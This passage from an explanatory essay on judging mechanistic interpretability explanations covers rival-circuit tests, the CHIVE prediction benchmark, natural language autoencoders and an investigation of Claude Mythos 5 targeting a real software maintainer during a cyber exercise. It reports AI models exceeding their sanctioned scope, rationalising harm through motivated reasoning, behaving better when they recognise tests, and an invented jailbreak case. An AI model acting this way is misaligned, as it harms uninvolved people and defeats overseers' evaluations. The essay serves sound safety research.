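A third approach judges explanations by their virtues, such as simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with a real case in which two research groups proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same network, although each had seemed valid. They hold that there is a correct explanation, and argue that certain virtues help identify it because explanations with those virtues are more likely to be true.

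### Two explanations, two repairs

An invented case shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request if the user presents it as fiction or claims to be a professional, but refuses if the user does both, perhaps because the combination resembles jailbreaks from its training. This is exclusive-or again, with fiction as A and the professional claim as B. Two explanations fit everything the developer has seen:

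- **Shared excuse.** One internal state registers that the user has given some excuse, and leads the model to answer. Another registers that there are two excuses, and blocks the answer. Weakening the "some excuse" state should therefore stop both kinds of prompt.
- **Separate excuses.** One state registers fiction without a professional claim, and another registers a professional claim without fiction. Each leads the model to answer, so the developer has to weaken both.

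A realist would say that the developer doesn't yet know what the model is doing and should keep investigating. This is sensible, because a repair based on the wrong explanation could leave one of the prompts still producing the harmful output. But realism doesn't provide a way to choose between the explanations. Comparing each one with the network's activations layer by layer may not help, because this requires a translation between the explanation and the activations, and different translations can make both explanations match. The network might also contain both mechanisms.

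Pluralism works well when explanations serve different purposes or describe different levels. For example, one team could use a broad feature as a warning sign while another traces narrow ones to plan a repair. But here both explanations serve the same purpose at the same level, and they imply different results if the developer weakens one state. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed in their experiments to find such conflicts. A pluralist can prefer whichever explanation leads to a successful repair, but the developer can only learn which one does by trying repairs.

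Simplicity is a poor guide in this case. The shared-excuse explanation takes four operations and the separate-excuses explanation takes five if the only operations are "and", "or" and "not". If "not both" and "A without B" also count as one operation each, both explanations take three. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. They say the field has not settled on one. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks.

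Precision and unification distinguish the two explanations better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the precision of an explanation $E$ as the average log-probability it gives to possible observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, assuming it is true. Unification is the part of this that comes from linking the observations together:

$$\text{Precision} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)\big], \qquad \text{Unification} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}\right]$$

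Suppose the developer is about to retrain the model and thinks each prompt has a 50% chance of still working afterwards. If the excuses share a state, either both prompts will work or neither will, and each outcome has a probability of 1/2. If the excuses have separate states that change independently, there are four possible outcomes with a probability of 1/4 each. With logarithms to base 2, the results are:

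| Explanation | Precision | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| Shared excuse | −1 | 1 |
| Separate excuses | −2 | 0 |

The shared-excuse explanation scores higher because it rules out more outcomes. That makes it worth testing early, though it may still be false. If retraining blocks only one of the prompts, the explanation is wrong. The developer could keep it by adding that the shared state works differently for professionals, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation worse if it can easily be adjusted in this way to fit conflicting data.

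They consider compact proofs a promising way to weigh several virtues of an explanation together. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy on a task is at least a certain level. A better explanation lets them prove a higher level with less computation. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models, so the method can't yet settle disputes about a model capable of blackmail.

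Under all three approaches, the developer therefore returns to experiments as long as the explanations predict different results. The approaches lead to different conclusions only if no possible experiment could distinguish the explanations. A realist would then say that a fact about the network remains unknown, while a pluralist could say that there is nothing left to decide. A developer who needs a repair doesn't have to settle that disagreement, because a repair is an intervention and both explanations predict the same result for every intervention.

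### Finding an intervention that separates the rivals

In the case of the two excuses, an interchange between the fiction prompt and the professional prompt would help. Under the separate-excuses explanation, some activation represents the state for fiction alone, and this state is off in the professional run. The developer can copy that activation from the professional run into the fiction run. Both states that lead to an answer would then be off, so the model should refuse. Under the shared-excuse explanation, the two runs have the same intermediate values, so the copy would change nothing and the model should still answer.

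This only works if each explanation also claims that nothing outside its own parts matters. Otherwise, someone who believes in a shared state could accept the refusal and reply that the network also has a second mechanism. Méloux and colleagues recommend that investigators justify leaving something out of an explanation by showing that it has no causal effect.

Yavuz reports an intervention that distinguishes between two explanations. Twelve neurons in a small version of Qwen seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons might have carried information about the particular city or supplied a constant signal that every answer needed. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions would disrupt the answer in the first case but not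 in the second. The replacement had almost no effect, which favours the constant signal.

### Reporting what the rivals have in common

When no available experiment can decide between rival explanations, investigators should report all of them and how hard they searched for others. For groups of neurons, Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of the smaller subsets that have the same effect and how strongly the model preferred its original answer. Readers can then tell whether "these 12 neurons" are the only group that has the effect or one of many.

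The safest claims are those that all the competing explanations support. In the invented case, both explanations imply that the network combines information about the two excuses before it answers or refuses. A developer could rely on that without settling whether there is a shared state, for example by testing any repair on prompts with one excuse and on prompts with both.

Rival explanations can have very little in common. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the "Mary and John" task that together used 7,382 connections, only 11 of which appeared in all 20. Those 11 connections alone could do the task with more than 90% accuracy, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. But the three were not essential when the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, because they found good circuits for each order that used none of them. What rival explanations share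 can therefore depend on how broadly the investigator defines the behaviour.

Rival explanations that disagree about individual connections may still agree about larger parts, such as whole layers, but this agreement can be almost uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five language models and found that circuits made of large components stay much the same from one example of a task to the next, but also overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to a task but vary from example to example. An investigator who makes only a broad claim, such as that certain middle layers produce the threat, should check that those layers don't matter just as much when the model writes a polite email.

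## Checking the finished explanation against new predictions

An explanation of one blackmail email should help someone predict what the model would have done in a slightly different situation. If the model threatened to reveal the affair in order to stop the replacement, adding an email that cancels the replacement should make the threat much less likely. If the threat is just as common afterwards, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if it fitted the original run well.

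A fair test relies on prompt changes that the investigator did not use to build the explanation. The investigator should write down the predictions before running the new prompts, because a vague explanation can be made to fit almost any result afterwards.

A prediction is also a poor test of an explanation if people could make it without looking inside the network. For example, anyone could guess that a model won't threaten to expose an affair it has never read about. An explanation based on internal states should therefore lead to better predictions than a careful reader could make from the transcript alone.

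### How CHIVE collects its predictions

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system, CHIVE, to test explanations this way on a large scale. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
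4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the open model Gemma made a coding error in a function that generates random numbers. The agent attributed the error to the names of the function's parameters. If that was right, renaming them should prevent the error.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the edits as correct answers. They turn each result into a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit changes the behaviour. They do not assume that these written explanations are correct, because language models wrote them and many probably leave out important details or are partly wrong.

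Thirty answers per prompt are enough to detect large effects but not small ones. If a behaviour occurs half the time, an edit has to change its rate by about 25 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.25$$

Trying many edits also produces false alarms. Suppose an investigator tries 15 edits that have no effect and tests each at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, at least one will seem to have an effect about 54% of the time. An investigator who bases an explanation on the most striking edit should test that edit again with fresh answers.

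### Why the tools did not improve the predictions

In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also consult a tool up to five times to read the activations of the model under study. The researchers tried three tools:

- sparse autoencoders
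- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations
- natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary text

Each tool had helped investigators in earlier tests on models trained specially for those tests. Here, none led to better predictions than the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with two models under study, three families of predictor and many attempts to make the predictors use the tools better.

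Without the transcript-only comparison, the tools might have looked useful. Suppose 60 of 100 proposed edits change the behaviour. Someone who always answers "yes" gets 60 right, and a careful reader of the transcripts might get 75. An investigator who also gets 75 right with a tool has done better than always answering "yes", but no better than reading the transcripts alone.

The tools sometimes helped. For the random-number function, the natural language autoencoder described the model as probably generating an integer "between min and max", which pointed the predictor to the misleading parameter names. In other cases, the tools missed relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains.

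Karvonen and colleagues also give a more general reason. Each question asks whether some feature of the prompt causes a behaviour. The tools' output almost always described both, but the transcript usually showed them already. The output almost never stated that one caused the other, so the predictor had to infer the causal link from hints spread over thousands of words.

The result is limited because most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Another limit is that anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions by making the edit, whereas developers usually turn to activations for questions they can't settle that way. Karvonen and colleagues still find it discouraging that the tools did not help even with simple behaviours.

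Developers also use the tools to make claims about what a model knew or believed, such as that it knew its code was hiding misbehaviour. These claims often imply a prediction about how the model would act if that knowledge or belief were edited. For example, "The model viewed getting around the permissions as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have stopped if it had viewed this as forbidden. The timing of the reading also matters, because a state recorded after the act may represent past deception rather than an intention to deceive.

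Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive and testing them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also recommend separating findings that only the tool revealed from those a reader could get by reading the transcript.

They used the same data to train two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on questions about planted hints, which had not appeared in the training data. Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and mixed results. A model that predicts its own behaviour well could help an investigator choose experiments, but its predictions would not describe the mechanism.

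### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a passage of text in place of the list of features:

$$h \;\xrightarrow{\;V\;}\; \text{text} \;\xrightarrow{\;R\;}\; \hat h$$

The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses three copies of one language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies an activation $h$. The second, the verbaliser $V$, turns $h$ into text. The third, the reconstructor $R$, produces an estimate of $h$ from this text alone. Training rewards text that lets $R$ closely match $h$.

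This score lets researchers train the system without knowing beforehand what any activation means. But as with sparse autoencoders, a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information described. Also, because the verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained together, a phrase could help the reconstructor for reasons a human reader would not guess.

Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated or human auditor had to find the single cause of these habits. Auditors with an autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

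This result is compatible with CHIVE's because the tool was used for a different task in each test. In the auditing test, it only had to suggest a motivation that the auditor had not thought of. In CHIVE, it had to help decide whether a cause that someone had already proposed was the right one. The auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and Anthropic calls the set-up a toy model of misalignment.

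Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the method's descriptions showed such signs 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations. The low rate in real conversations shows that the method doesn't report suspicion everywhere. But tests differ from ordinary conversations in many ways, so the comparison can't show that every report of suspicion was correct.

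The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the conversation. An investigator can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript, but the transcript can't show whether the model had a thought that the description attributes to it. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The computation required also limits the method, since describing a single activation takes hundreds of tokens.

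### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and their usual cyber safeguards off. According to UK AISI, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model targeted the maintainer of a software project unconnected to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

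In the transcript, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as part of the exercise. This suggests that the model acted because it believed the maintainer was not real. If so, the incident looks more like a mistake than misalignment. The transcript alone can't show whether that belief affected what the model did. In August, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the researchers did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

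The simple explanation predicts that the model would have stopped if it had clear evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without internet access. During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise.

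From each version of the summary, they let the model resume the task, with another program inventing realistic replies from its tools. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it still continued:

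| Additions to the summary | Runs in which Mythos 5 continued |
|---|---|
| 16 pieces of information about the situation | 25 of 25 |
| The same 16, plus an explicit instruction not to proceed | 3 of 25 |

The researchers counted preparing or attempting a harmful action as continuing, as well as completing one.

The first row contradicts the prediction. The second shows that Mythos 5 could act on the summary's contents, so it can't have continued in the first 25 runs simply because it ignored the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise the three worrying runs in which the model disregarded the instruction. The fall from 25 to 3 is at least as informative for explaining the behaviour, because it shows that a prohibition affected the model's actions in this replay far more than facts about the victim did.

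Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

### Two explanations of the gap

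While working on the task, Mythos 5 may not have used the information about the maintainer. Or it may have reasoned its way back to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, because that conclusion allowed it to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues think the second explanation is likely and call it motivated reasoning.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments were for the maintainer being simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. Some of the one-sidedness may come from the researchers, who knew that the maintainer was real and could easily have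 overlooked bad arguments for that conclusion.

Other runs fit the first explanation better. For every model that continued, at least 43% of the runs in which it did so contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people, and therefore no explicit argument for dismissing that harm.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions. An investigator could remove sentences claiming that the target was simulated and resample until they no longer reappear, as Macar and colleagues did with the blackmail reasoning. If those sentences help the model to continue, it should stop more often without them. If the model isn't using the information, removing them should make little difference. The investigator could also give the model an easy, permitted way to finish the exercise. If the invalid arguments exist to keep the task going, they should then become less common.

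### What internal readings could add

The replay experiments relied on Mythos 5's actions, answers and written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify the answers and reasoning, since both come from the model under investigation. The model's activations are another source of evidence about the moment it acted.

Suppose a natural language autoencoder described the maintainer as a real person at the point where the model wrote "persona". This would suggest that the network represented the truth while the text stated something false. If the autoencoder instead described the maintainer as simulated, the text would look more like a sincere mistake. Neither description would show that the representation affected what the model did, and the experiment with 16 additions gives some reason to doubt that it did.

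Activation patching could test this more directly. The investigator would record the activations when Mythos 5 correctly answers that the maintainer is real, find the part that carries this information, and copy it into a run in which the model is working on the task. If the model then stopped, the investigator could conclude that the information can affect its actions but normally fails to reach the parts of the network that determine them. If the model carried on, the investigator would have to look at how it weighs harm against finishing the task. Either result would need caution, because answering a question and working on a long task may produce quite different activations, and the patch could therefore put the model in an unnatural state.

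Before Anthropic's October assessment, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed this incident and earlier ones to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Both alignment terms describe behaviour, much as "lazy" did for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

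Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of the unsanctioned behaviour in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

These figures could mean that Anthropic had fixed the problem, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested than Mythos 5, which considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might not behave well elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

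An intervention on an earlier model shows how researchers could investigate whether a good score depends on the model recognising the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in Anthropic's tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. This is good evidence that the perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. The true rate may not be 8%, though, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and steering can have effects of its own.

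### New aims for interpretability research

The Sonnet result influenced Neel Nanda, whose mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in December 2025. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks as fully as possible. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability.

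Nanda gives two main reasons in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. First, Anthropic's researchers had found the direction for test awareness by subtracting activations on one kind of prompt from those on another, while attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing. Second, his own team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and learned little while it measured only how well they rebuilt activations. When the team tried them on practical tasks, the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods, such as probes and steering vectors, were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

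Nanda still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but he warns that "it's really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research." His team tries to limit curiosity-driven work to about two weeks before looking for a task that can test whether the findings are true and useful.

One objection is that searching for principled methods often leads to more new ideas than searching for the easiest method that works. A tool can also do well on a practical task without researchers learning when it will fail. Subtracting one direction was enough to expose a problem in Sonnet 4.5, but knowing whether this would work on the next model requires understanding how the model recognises tests and uses that information. But a detailed mechanism is hard to defend as progress if it doesn't lead to better predictions, so concrete tasks are useful for ambitious research too.

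Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Its main goal used to be to divide networks into interpretable components and describe how they work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research on model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

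One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Incidents like the one at UK AISI have also increased demand for investigations into why a model misbehaved. Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

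CHIVE's result challenges this plan. If the causes of incidents are as hard to read from activations as the causes of coding mistakes were, the new tools will mostly supply hypotheses, and investigators will still need interventions to test them. The tools could become more valuable relative to reading the transcript as written reasoning becomes less informative. Researchers could check this by repeating the CHIVE comparison on models that write little of their reasoning.

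### A checklist for judging an explanation

A reader can ask eight questions about any report that claims to explain a harmful output:

1. Does it define the behaviour precisely and say how often it occurs?
2. What is the contrast case, and what else differs between the two situations?
3. Where does the explanation start and stop, and does it leave out tools, earlier text or random choices that made a difference?
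4. Which parts of the network does it name, and what evidence supports their labels?
5. Did the investigators intervene on those parts at natural strengths, and did they measure the effects on ordinary tasks?
6. Which rival explanations did they look for, and what ruled them out?
7. What did the explanation predict about situations that played no part in building it, and were those predictions right?
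8. Could someone with only the transcript have predicted the same results?
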